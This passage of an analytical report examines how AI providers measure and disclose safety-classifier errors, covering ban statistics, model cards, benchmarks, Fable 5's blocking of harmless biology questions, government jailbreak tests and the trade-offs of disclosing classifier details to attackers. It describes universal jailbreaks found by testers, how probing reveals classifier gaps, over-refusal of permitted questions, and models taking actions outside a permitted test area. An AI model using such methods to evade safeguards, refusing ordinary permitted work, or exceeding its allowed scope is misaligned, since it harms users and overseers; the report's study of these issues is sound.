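| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |

The last column, about one account in 700, would be Anthropic's rate of wrong bans only if everyone it wrongly banned had appealed and won. Many people probably don't bother to appeal, or open another account. Suppose wrongly banned users were as likely to appeal as other banned users, and Anthropic judged every appeal correctly. The share of bans that were wrong would then equal the share of appeals that succeeded. For the first half of 2025 that share was 2.9%, which would mean about 20,000 wrongly banned accounts rather than 1,000. If reviewers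 also rejected some justified appeals, the number would be higher.

A false-positive rate is the share of innocent users who were banned. Even the exact number of wrong bans would show only what share of bans were wrong, because the page does not say how many users Anthropic has. The figures are also not specific to classifiers. Anthropic bans accounts based on various kinds of detection and monitoring, and a classifier that sends a chemist's question to a weaker model may never lead to a ban. The figures also exclude misuse that went undetected.

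The total number of bans is just as hard to interpret. It fell by 37% and then more than doubled, which could reflect changes in misuse, the number of users, the rules or the quality of detection. One person opening thousands of fake accounts would also raise the count. Anthropic says it regularly updates its classifiers in response to how people use its models, so a six-month total may cover several classifier versions.

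A change in detection method can affect the hub's child-safety counts. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. At the time, it described its method as hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A later version of the page, archived by Anthropic, adds detection classifiers, which can also find new images. A rise in reports after this change could come entirely from better detection. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) makes the same point about national hotlines, whose totals depend on how much companies detect and report as well as how much abuse there is.

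Enforcement counts are still worth publishing because they show that the company acts on its rules, how many people this affects and whether appeals ever succeed. To estimate how many bans are wrong, Anthropic could re-examine a random sample of all banned accounts, including those whose owners didn't appeal. If 3% of bans were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would usually give an estimate within about one percentage point of the true rate. Finding accounts that should have been banned but weren't would be much harder, for the same reasons that misses are hard to find in live traffic generally.

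Anthropic updated the hub's page on voluntary commitments on 23 July 2026. It also uses the hub to publish tables that European law requires, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

### What a single accuracy score leaves out

OpenAI reports one number per category for its Moderation API, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve shows a classifier's precision and recall at every possible threshold, and the area under it is 1 if the classifier scores every harmful message above every harmless one.

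A common way to estimate the area is to go down the list of messages from the highest score to the lowest, note the precision at each harmful one, and take the average. In the invented list of ten messages used earlier to explain thresholds, the harmful ones are in first, second, fourth and seventh place. The precision at those points is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, so the AUPRC is

(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.83.

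This happens to be almost the same as OpenAI's score for harassment.

| Category | AUPRC on text | Also accepts images |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 | Yes |
| Violence | 0.875 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 | No |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Yes |
| Harassment | 0.832 | No |
| Stated intent to self-harm | 0.826 | Yes |
| Graphic violence | 0.822 | Yes |
| Hate | 0.790 | No |
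| Advice on illicit acts | 0.747 | No |
| Illicit acts involving violence or weapons | 0.725 | No |
| Threatening hate | 0.711 | No |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 | Yes |
| Threatening harassment | 0.637 | No |

Each score depends on how common harmful texts were in the test, which makes the scores hard to compare. If every harmless message in the invented list appeared ten times with the same score, the precision at the four harmful messages would be 1/1, 2/2, 3/13 and 4/34. The AUPRC would drop from 0.83 to 0.59, although the classifier had not changed. OpenAI's sheet does not give the share of harmful texts in each category, so threatening harassment may have the lowest score because the classifier handles it badly, because it was rare in the test data, or both.

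A developer also cannot work out from the AUPRC how many harmful messages would get through. The service returns a yes or no for each category, so OpenAI must have chosen a threshold for each, but the sheet doesn't give the thresholds or the recall and false-positive rate they produce. Developers receive the underlying scores too and can set their own thresholds, but to do this sensibly they need labeled examples from their own product. OpenAI makes this a little easier by linking to the public dataset used in its tests.

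Six of the 13 categories accept images, but the sheet reports scores only for text. OpenAI says the latest version is more accurate than its predecessor across forty languages but gives no figure for any of them. It also mentions comparing the classifier with Perspective API, another tool for detecting abusive comments, but does not include Perspective's results. The tests date from the classifier's release in September 2024, so the results were about 20 months old when the sheet came out in June 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that the tests do not cover newer datasets.

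OpenAI warns that the classifier may judge otherwise identical sentences differently depending on which group they mention. To reduce this bias, OpenAI trained the classifier on artificial sentences, such as one calling a certain group selfish, and on copies that replaced the group with an object, such as a blanket. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised an earlier version's average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. A developer cannot tell from this overall gain whether the current version still flags harmless posts about some groups more often than harmless posts about others.

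### Classifiers that follow a customer's own policy

A single error rate would be almost meaningless for some newer classifiers, because their accuracy depends partly on how clearly the customer writes the policy they apply. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two such models, which anyone can download and use to label text according to their own policy. The models may make many more mistakes with a vague policy than with a clear, narrow one.

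The report's safety metrics measure how the models behave in a chat with users, which is not what OpenAI built them for. OpenAI ran these tests because people can use a downloaded model however they like. It also compared languages in a chat setting, and cautions that this comparison does not directly measure how well the models classify content in those languages. A platform that moderates posts in Hindi, for example, would need its own test.

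The PDF version, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, lists two further limits. A classifier trained for one specific job may do better on complex risks, and the models can be too slow and need too much computing power to check everything on a large platform. Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's similar internal tool, has the same speed and computing problem. OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait.

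An accuracy figure for the larger model alone doesn't show a customer how much harmful content the whole system catches. The image system blocks a harmful request if either layer catches it, but when a small classifier chooses what a larger one examines, both have to catch it. Two classifiers with 80% recall and unrelated misses would together catch 96% of harmful content in the first arrangement but only 64% in the second. A company could truthfully advertise the larger model's 80% recall while its platform missed more than a third of the harmful content.

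Customers can at least check a downloadable classifier themselves. Outside researchers did this with Meta's Llama Guard 3 and found that it missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts in their test.

### OpenAI's card for a child-abuse classifier

Hash matching cannot recognise an abuse image that nobody has catalogued, so platforms also use classifiers that estimate from the picture itself whether it shows abuse. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, calls OpenAI's model card the first ever for such a classifier. (ROOST was a partner in the launch and built the classifier into Coop, its tool for reviewing flagged content, so it is not a neutral judge.)

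OpenAI reports results for both photographs and AI-generated images, and by age, race and sex. According to ROOST, OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that it has not been tested on video. OpenAI also explains that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, mainly because the base rates differ. These warnings are useful to customers such as a platform that hosts mostly video, which can see that the card's figures do not apply to most of its content.

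The most widely reported figures compare the new classifier with OpenAI's existing tool. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, and that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. The second figure follows from the first. If 52% as many flags include the same number of abusive images, each flag is 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be right.

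Comparing how many harmless images two tools flag does not show how many abusive images they miss. Suppose an old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse, and missed another 100 abusive images. A new tool flags 520 and finds the same 100. Reviewers benefit because they look at 480 fewer harmless images, and precision rises from 10% to 19%, but recall stays at 50%. If the old tool had missed only five abusive images, the comparison would look the same, but recall would be 95% for both tools.

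Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds results from three companies that tried the classifier early:

- At fal, which runs image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This is a form of precision, and it covers only the images about which the classifier was most certain.
- At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier.
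- SafetyKit, which sells content-review software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall, but for a single kind of material.

Ranking the companies by these percentages or averaging them would be a mistake. Readers can calculate a miss rate from only one of the three, the 90%, and that 10% miss rate does not apply to photographs.

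### The argument for cards in child safety

Customers can test most classifiers on examples they collect themselves, but this is rarely possible for CSAM. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that possessing the images is a crime in most places. Few organisations can lawfully hold a test set, so customers depend on what the provider tells them.

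Customers also have few alternatives. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, an article by researchers from ROOST, Hugging Face and Cornell, counted fewer than five commercially available classifiers for new CSAM. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API made up most of the outside classifiers that platforms disclosed using. Both cover images and video, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. In October 2025, OpenAI listed Safer among the tools it used to find abuse material.

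A platform needs the error rates on a model card to run its child-safety work. Suppose a site receives a million images a day and its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then have to clear about 1,000 harmless images a day in addition to handling the real abuse. If the site has three reviewers, it may have to raise the threshold and accept more misses. Without error rates at several thresholds, it would discover the workload only after switching the classifier on, and it might never discover the misses. A platform also needs results by age and type of image. If it knows that a classifier works poorly on images of very young children, it can send those images to reviewers at a lower score.

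According to the article, nobody published a card earlier because of the market and the law. Buyers are few and switching is expensive, so a provider gains little by publishing a careful evaluation, and the legal limits on the images make one hard to carry out. ROOST calls the result a "tragedy of first movers", in which the first company to publish its weaknesses may look worse than competitors that have published nothing, even if its product is better.

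OpenAI was in a better position than most to go first. NCMEC helped it build and evaluate the classifier, and because OpenAI gives the tool to approved organisations for free, an unflattering figure would lose it few sales. A smaller company that depends on selling one classifier would be taking a bigger risk. Rodriguez and colleagues, including Camille François of ROOST, hope the card will lead others to follow. The card alone does not remove the disadvantage of going first, but it gives customers an example they can ask other providers to match.

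Publishing more cards would not make the products comparable if each company chose its own test images, because easier images produce better results. OpenAI's card therefore calls for shared, independent tests of CSAM detection, and ROOST has begun studying the accuracy of existing tools.

The industry's own guidance is mostly about responding to abuse and reporting cases. The Tech Coalition, an industry association for child safety, published recommendations on what to do when someone discloses child sexual exploitation to an AI system, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commissioned. It also contributed to OpenAI's guidance for developers, which covers rules for users, detection tools, and ways to review and report flagged material. As Business Standard describes them, neither set of guidance asks companies to publish how often their classifiers are wrong.

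ROOST has tried to put mild pressure on classifier providers to publish model card information. Its tool Coop displays a model card by default for every outside classifier that a customer connects. If the provider has published nothing, the customer sees the empty fields.

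## Testing the providers' figures from outside

If a provider publishes no error rates for a classifier, or rates that a customer doubts, outsiders have to measure them. They can run the classifier on a public benchmark, a shared collection of labeled examples, but only if the provider offers the classifier as a separate product. They can also send harmless questions to a live product such as Claude and count how many are blocked, which gives a fair idea of false positives but shows little about misses. Most outside evidence on misses in frontier models comes from government institutes and hired specialists, who need privileged access from the provider.

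### Public benchmarks

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) compares classifiers from OpenAI, Meta, Google, NVIDIA and others on 7,232 prompts. The company, which ranks AI models, took the prompts from three public collections.

| Collection | Prompts used | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest (2024) | 1,699 | Prompts written by people and by machines |
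| ToxicChat (2023) | 5,083 | Real users' prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic |
| XSTest (2023) | 450 | 250 harmless prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 harmful ones |

It reported recall, specificity (the share of harmless prompts that a classifier lets through) and F1, which combines precision and recall in one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Like the AUPRC on OpenAI's sheet, F1 depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the classifier. A hypothetical classifier with 80% recall and 95% specificity on every collection would have 93% precision and an F1 of 0.86 on XSTest. On ToxicChat, where harmful prompts are much rarer, its precision would be 55% and its F1 0.65. Artificial Analysis gave the three collections equal weight in its headline average, so that average describes a mix of traffic that probably no product has.

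The separate results for recall and specificity are more useful because they show that some classifiers caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis concluded that no single classifier suits every product. It also recorded a safe-or-unsafe verdict for each prompt, so its results show how OpenAI's Moderation API performs at a working threshold. OpenAI's own sheet does not include this information.

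Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron classifiers were among those tested. It says it worked independently, and it published its prompts and settings, so readers could repeat most of the work. Some of those settings may have affected the results more than the partnership did. Several classifiers apply whatever policy the customer supplies, and Artificial Analysis wrote the policies for them. Its policy for Google's ShieldGemma covered more than the four categories Google advertises, so a low score could reflect the policy's wording. The test covered only users' prompts, although many products also check the model's answers.

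Among academic tests, *Reasoning's Razor* offers a fairer basis for ranking classifiers than F1, because it compares their recall at the same false-positive rate.

### How test questions leak into training

Classifier developers can download public benchmarks like anyone else. They may also pick up test questions by accident, because the questions get copied to websites and code collections where developers gather training data. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that developers sometimes acknowledge this in a system card, in a statement called a contamination disclosure. Contamination can inflate a classifier's score. If a classifier has memorised a fifth of the harmful prompts in a test and catches 70% of the rest, its measured recall will be 76%.

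A benchmark can also lose value without any copying. A developer who trains ten versions of a classifier and releases the one with the best benchmark score has fitted the product to the test. The Allen Institute for AI made both WildGuardTest and WildGuard, one of the classifiers that Artificial Analysis tested on that benchmark. WildGuard may have an advantage simply because its makers also defined what counts as harmful in the test.

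OpenAI found signs of leakage in a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit one flaw, then succeeded by recalling a different, published one. In response, OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. The same remedy would work for classifiers, but someone has to keep writing new examples, and each set starts to become less useful as a test once it is public.

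Testers can keep their questions private instead. This protects the benchmark when the classifier runs on the tester's own computers, but testing an online product means sending the questions to the provider.

### Querying Claude Fable 5

Anthropic does not offer Fable 5's classifiers separately, so outsiders had to test the whole product. They had little time, because Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collects several early measurements.

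| Tester | Material | Refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful tasks | About 8% |
| Artificial Analysis | Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 9% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks that a model carries out by itself | About 35% |

These testers wanted to measure Fable 5's capabilities, not false positives, but the classifiers interfered with the tests. Vals AI therefore scored the model twice, first with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused and then with every refusal counted as a failure. The score on its overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on the science questions in GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

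Those two scores give a good estimate of how often the classifiers fired. The 37.6-point drop consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Fable 5 refused at least 38% of the set. It refused at most 44%, because it answered the other 56% correctly by itself.

The figures for Agents' Last Exam are harder to reconcile. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 stepped in. If 35% of tasks were in the second group, the combined pass rate would be about 21%, but the article gives 22.0%. The testers may have counted refusals and completed tasks differently, so the 35% is best treated as approximate.

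The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to do its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The foundation did not want to hand over its private questions.

### The test with 43 blocked questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a self-published web page, is the most direct attempt to measure false positives. Its anonymous author used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to give Fable 5 the first 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in the MMLU exam collection. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them under the same conditions.

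| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The method is simple and mostly sound. Every question had the same instructions, a script sorted the outcomes, and the run with Opus 4.8 rules out a fault in the questions or the software. One blocked question, about natural selection in giraffes, seems harmless.

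The overall rate of 36% means little, though, because it depends on which subjects the author picked. Adding ten more subjects like philosophy, with no further blocks, would have lowered it to 16%. The samples are also small. The author stresses that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but if the true rates were equal, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in ten. The classifier blocked none of the 15 computer-security questions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 20%. The near-total refusals that Vals AI found in cybersecurity suggest that this result may not extend beyond exam questions.

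The page itself also calls for caution. It has no date, so readers cannot be sure which version of the classifier the author tested. The author recorded the blocks as error messages, whereas *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes Claude Code as switching automatically to Opus 4.8. A difference in software version or settings could explain this, but the author is anonymous, so readers cannot ask. The author does name the page's data files and scripts, and warns that the rates are a snapshot.

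The main result is still believable because better-identified sources agree with it. Vals AI found nearly the same thing in biology, and Anthropic acknowledged launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. No such sources support the exact percentages for chemistry and medicine, so those deserve less weight. The author also counts every blocked exam question as a false positive, though some may fall within Anthropic's safety margin.

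### How 36% and "less than 5%" can both be true

Anthropic's early usage data looked far better, with at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions running without a fallback to Opus 4.8, according to Puresource News. That figure covers all use of the model, and most users were not asking about biology.

In the four subjects where the anonymous author found blocks, the classifiers stopped 43 of 60 questions, or 72%. If each session contained one question and the classifiers never fired on other subjects, about 7% of all sessions (5/72) would have to concern those four subjects for fallbacks to reach 5% of sessions. The two results are compatible if the real share is lower, which is plausible for a product that many people use for programming. Fallbacks in cybersecurity and sessions with several biology questions would lower the 7% limit somewhat.

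The count of fallbacks could also depend on how a fallback is defined. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a plain refusal unless they turn the fallback on, and the count might leave those refusals out.

A student revising for a biology exam would have learned nothing useful from the 95% figure and much more from the outside tests, but those tests went out of date quickly. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next release, describes false positives as less of a problem than at Fable 5's launch, even though Anthropic had widened the safety margin for cybersecurity.

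Measuring misses this way is much harder. The tester would have to send dangerous requests, and judging the answers takes expertise that few people have. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly make such requests, so an independent researcher could lose access before finishing the test.

### What government institutes found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. For one set of tests on biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance, and model versions with some protections removed. AISI could also read the reasoning that OpenAI's safety monitor produces as it judges a conversation.

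In April 2026, AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in agentic use, where the model carries out a long series of steps with software tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not check the final setup. OpenAI also hired outside red-teamers and reports that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had confirmed. This is good evidence about those attacks but much weaker evidence about attacks that nobody had yet tried.

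AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards between rounds. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* adds that AISI often found them within hours and that they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private companies had also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

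The same card reports that OpenAI's monitoring system had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity on deliberately difficult examples. These averages are weak evidence that the system would catch someone who has a universal jailbreak.

AISI's times are not estimates of how long a criminal would need. While testing GPT-5.6, AISI's testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts. An equally skilled outsider would probably take longer, but nobody has published a way to estimate how much longer. Criminals may also have months to work on an attack, or may copy a jailbreak from someone else.

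Jailbreak times are more useful for comparing models that the same team has tested with similar access. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The reported times of "six hours" for GPT-5.5 and "often within hours" for GPT-5.6 are too imprecise to show any improvement.

### Two accounts of Fable 5

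The evidence on Fable 5 is less clear. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's model card as reporting that AISI jailbroke the model within hours in single exchanges and within days in agentic work. But Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, AISI and others had found no universal jailbreak before launch.

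Both accounts can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on too narrow a range of requests to count as universal. CNAS calls the GPT-5.5 jailbreak universal but does not use the word for this one. Neither account gives the number of kinds of request the jailbreak unlocked, which a reader would need to know to judge how serious the finding was.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them in June. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has real expertise and its verdict is favourable, but the account is Anthropic's and gives no time, success rate or description of what CAISI tried. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic says only that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

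Some government tests don't measure classifiers, because the testers switch the classifiers off to measure what the model itself can do. OpenAI (2026) describes a test that AISI began in July 2026, in which models from two companies took 19 actions outside the permitted test area. The incident raised serious questions about containment but provided no data on the cyber classifiers' error rates, because AISI had disabled them. OpenAI afterwards announced a review of its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests to lower safeguards.

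### Who decides what the public learns

The findings on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 appear in the developers' own cards, so the developers choose much of the wording and detail, though OpenAI did publish unfavourable results about its safeguards. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6's safeguards summarises a longer internal report and omits details that could help attackers. AISI also publishes under its own name. Its blog lists a September 2026 post on unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations, so it can publicise findings that a developer might not welcome.

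AISI still depends on developers for early access to models. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly declined to give it Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had given no public reason when ITPro published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The UK Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get new models from either company.

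The Mythos version has looser safeguards than Fable 5.1, so this first refusal mainly affected tests of what the model can do. A wider refusal would also affect classifiers. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI had worked with early safeguards and classifier data, and that Anthropic had used AISI's findings to improve its defences. AISI can still find problems after a launch, but by then the public is already using the model.

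US testers may gain access as British testers lose it. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June included testing before release, with its own staff working beside the testers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside specialists to work within AI companies as embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported.

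An embedded evaluator could run checks that other outsiders cannot, such as reviewing traffic that a classifier let through, recalculating a published error rate, or confirming that the version tested is the version released. AISI could not make that last check for GPT-5.5. The September pledges promised access, but the public will learn more about classifier errors only if the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's approval.

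## What an attacker can gain from disclosure

OpenAI left some details out of its public account of GPT-5.6's safeguards because they could help attackers. Some facts about a classifier would save an attacker a lot of work, but others are useless for an attack or quickly become obvious to anyone who uses the product. The table ranks possible disclosures from least to most useful to an attacker. The order is a judgement based on how classifiers work, not a measurement.

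| Disclosure | Use to an attacker | Could an attacker learn it by using the product? |
|---|---|---|
| That a classifier exists | Almost none | Yes, from the first block |
| Its broad topics | Very little | Yes, from a few blocks |
| Error rates for all traffic | Very little | Only a rough guess |
| The threshold, as a bare number | Very little | No |
| Error rates by category | Little for broad fields, more for narrow ones | Roughly, with many requests |
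| The written rules | Moderate | Partly, with many requests |
| The score of each request | High | Only if the product returns it |
| The classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Very high for skilled attackers | No, but they could build a rough imitation |
| A working example of a gap | Very high for anyone, until the provider fixes it | Yes, after a search that may take hours or weeks |

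Keeping the first two secret would achieve nothing. Anthropic even tells developers which classifier blocked a request. An attacker who knows that overall recall is 95% can infer that some harmful requests get through, which any attacker already assumes, but can't tell which ones.

Error rates by category help an attacker more when the categories are narrower. Suppose a field has ten sub-topics, and the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests in nine of them and 80% in the tenth. An attacker who would accept any sub-topic and picks one at random for each attempt needs about 34 attempts, on average, to get one request through. An attacker who knows which sub-topic is weak needs an average of five. The combined rate of 97.1% doesn't show which sub-topic is weak, and neither the combined rate nor the separate rates help an attacker who needs an answer in one of the nine strong sub-topics.

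Knowing that a classifier's threshold is 0.7 is of little use to an attacker who can't see the scores. Seeing the score of each request helps far more, because the attacker can tell whether a change brought the request closer to passing. OpenAI's Moderation API returns scores so that customers can set their own thresholds. Returning scores is useful for moderating comments but would be a poor choice for a weapons classifier.

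An attacker who reads the written rules learns what the provider has chosen to allow, but not where the gaps are, because a gap is a place where the classifier fails to follow those rules. Anthropic has already published a detailed account of its rules for cybersecurity.

A skilled attacker who has a classifier's weights can test as many requests as they like on their own computer, without being monitored or banned. Anyone can already download the weights of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. For some classifiers, the weights alone would be less useful. The first stage of the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe reads numbers from inside the main model, so an attacker would need that model too.

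Attackers need the least skill when a report includes a working example. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure by researchers. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. The danger may pass sooner for a classifier on a provider's own servers, because the provider can fix it for everyone at once, whereas each owner of a vulnerable program has to install an update. That is a good reason to delay publishing the example until the fix is in place, but a weak reason to withhold it forever.

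### Why a classifier has no secret key

Opponents of secrecy often appeal to a rule from cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put this as "the enemy knows the system". Only the key, a short piece of information that the sender and receiver share, has to stay secret.

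The rule that only the key needs to be secret works for ciphers because a key is easy to replace, honest users have it and attackers don't, and watching a good cipher in use reveals practically nothing about the key. No part of a learned classifier has all these properties. Honest users and attackers use the same classifier, and each response reveals a little about its decision boundary. The weights are the nearest thing to a key, but replacing them means retraining, and the new version may repeat some of the old mistakes. People can also find a gap by accident, while guessing a modern key by luck is practically impossible.

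Kerckhoffs's principle is still useful for deciding which secrets to rely on. Cryptographers take it to mean that a system should depend on as few secrets as possible, and on those that are easiest to change after a leak. A provider can change a threshold in minutes, but rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier takes much longer. If a classifier would become worthless once its weights leaked, its protection is fragile even while they remain secret. But the principle does not require publication. Governments often keep their cipher designs secret, and those ciphers may still be secure if the designs leak.

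### Hidden pits and hidden cameras

Soldiers have traditionally hidden their defences, while many computer-security experts believe that hiding them achieves little. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) tries to explain when each side is right. It gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, which works well against the first intruder. But if that intruder survives, or a companion sees the fall, later intruders walk around it.

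According to Swire, the value of secrecy depends on three things:

- whether attackers can try repeatedly,
- how much they learn from each attempt,
- whether they can pass on what they learn.

An attacker can probe a firewall thousands of times with almost no effort, see which attempts succeed and publish them. These three abilities weaken the case for secrecy for most software.

A hidden camera is different because an intruder can walk past it many times and learn nothing. Swire therefore thinks secrecy remains valuable for surveillance even where it has stopped working for other defences. A live classifier that blocks requests is like the pit, since refusals can guide an attack by showing which attempts failed. Anthropic and OpenAI also analyse accounts and misuse patterns afterwards, which is more like the camera. A safeguard that acts without telling the user, such as the one Fable 5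 had, is also like the camera. A provider therefore has a much better reason to hide how it detects suspicious accounts than to hide which topics it blocks. Surveillance still reveals something when the provider acts on it, because an attacker who loses an account can infer that somebody was watching.

Swire also suggests moving the pits between attacks, so that a map of the old ones becomes useless. A provider can do something similar by retraining its classifier, but honest users must then relearn which requests work. Retraining helps only if the new version's gaps differ from the old ones.

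The later paper *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) also considers the benefit to defenders. It sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, and names each of the four combinations. This report adds the examples about classifiers.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the existence of a classifier | Open source: error rates for broad fields, and how the provider measured them |
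| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: how the provider detects suspicious accounts | Information sharing: a working example of a gap |

Who should receive a working example of a gap depends on who can repair it. Everyone who runs a downloadable classifier has to repair their own copy, so they all need to hear about the gap. Only Anthropic can repair a classifier on its own servers, so telling the public first would mainly help attackers. Other developers may still need the details if their classifiers have the same weakness, but Anthropic can tell them privately.

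### What probing costs

*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) notes that Swire's model ranks its factors as high or low, without numbers. An invented example can supply some.

Suppose that finding a gap takes 200 probes, meaning test requests, and that each one carries a 1% risk of a ban. If the risks are independent and a banned attacker can't return, the chance of finishing is

0.99²⁰⁰ = 13%.

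A disclosure that halves the attacker's work raises the chance of finishing to 37%, so the secret was valuable. But if new accounts are free, the attacker always finishes eventually, and the same disclosure saves about one account.

| Probes needed | Chance of finishing if a ban is permanent | Average number of bans if new accounts are free |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13% | 2 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 |

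Swire described the same problem with copies of a program. Someone who has only one copy won't risk an attack that might disable it, but someone with many copies won't mind losing a few.

Cooperation between attackers weakens secrecy in much the same way. If ten attackers work separately with one account each, there is a 76% chance that at least one completes the 200 probes before losing the account. If they share their results, they need only 200 probes in total, and they will almost certainly complete them before losing all ten accounts.

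The security expert Dave Aitel objected to Swire's example because an attacker can run a program as often as necessary and never needs a second copy. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) quotes Swire's answer that this isn't always possible when the program runs on someone else's system. Aitel's objection applies to classifiers that anyone can download. Swire's answer applies to those on a provider's servers, but only as long as the provider can keep banned users out. Checking users' identities would therefore make the provider's other secrets more valuable, though it would also reduce honest users' privacy.

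Probing also gives the provider information. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011) asks whether a system can gain security by learning an attacker's methods from the attacker's own queries. In the example, 200 probes leave 200 records, any of which might lead the provider to the gap. A disclosure that cuts the search to 20 probes removes 180 of these chances. This drawback remains even when accounts are free, provided that someone examines the records.

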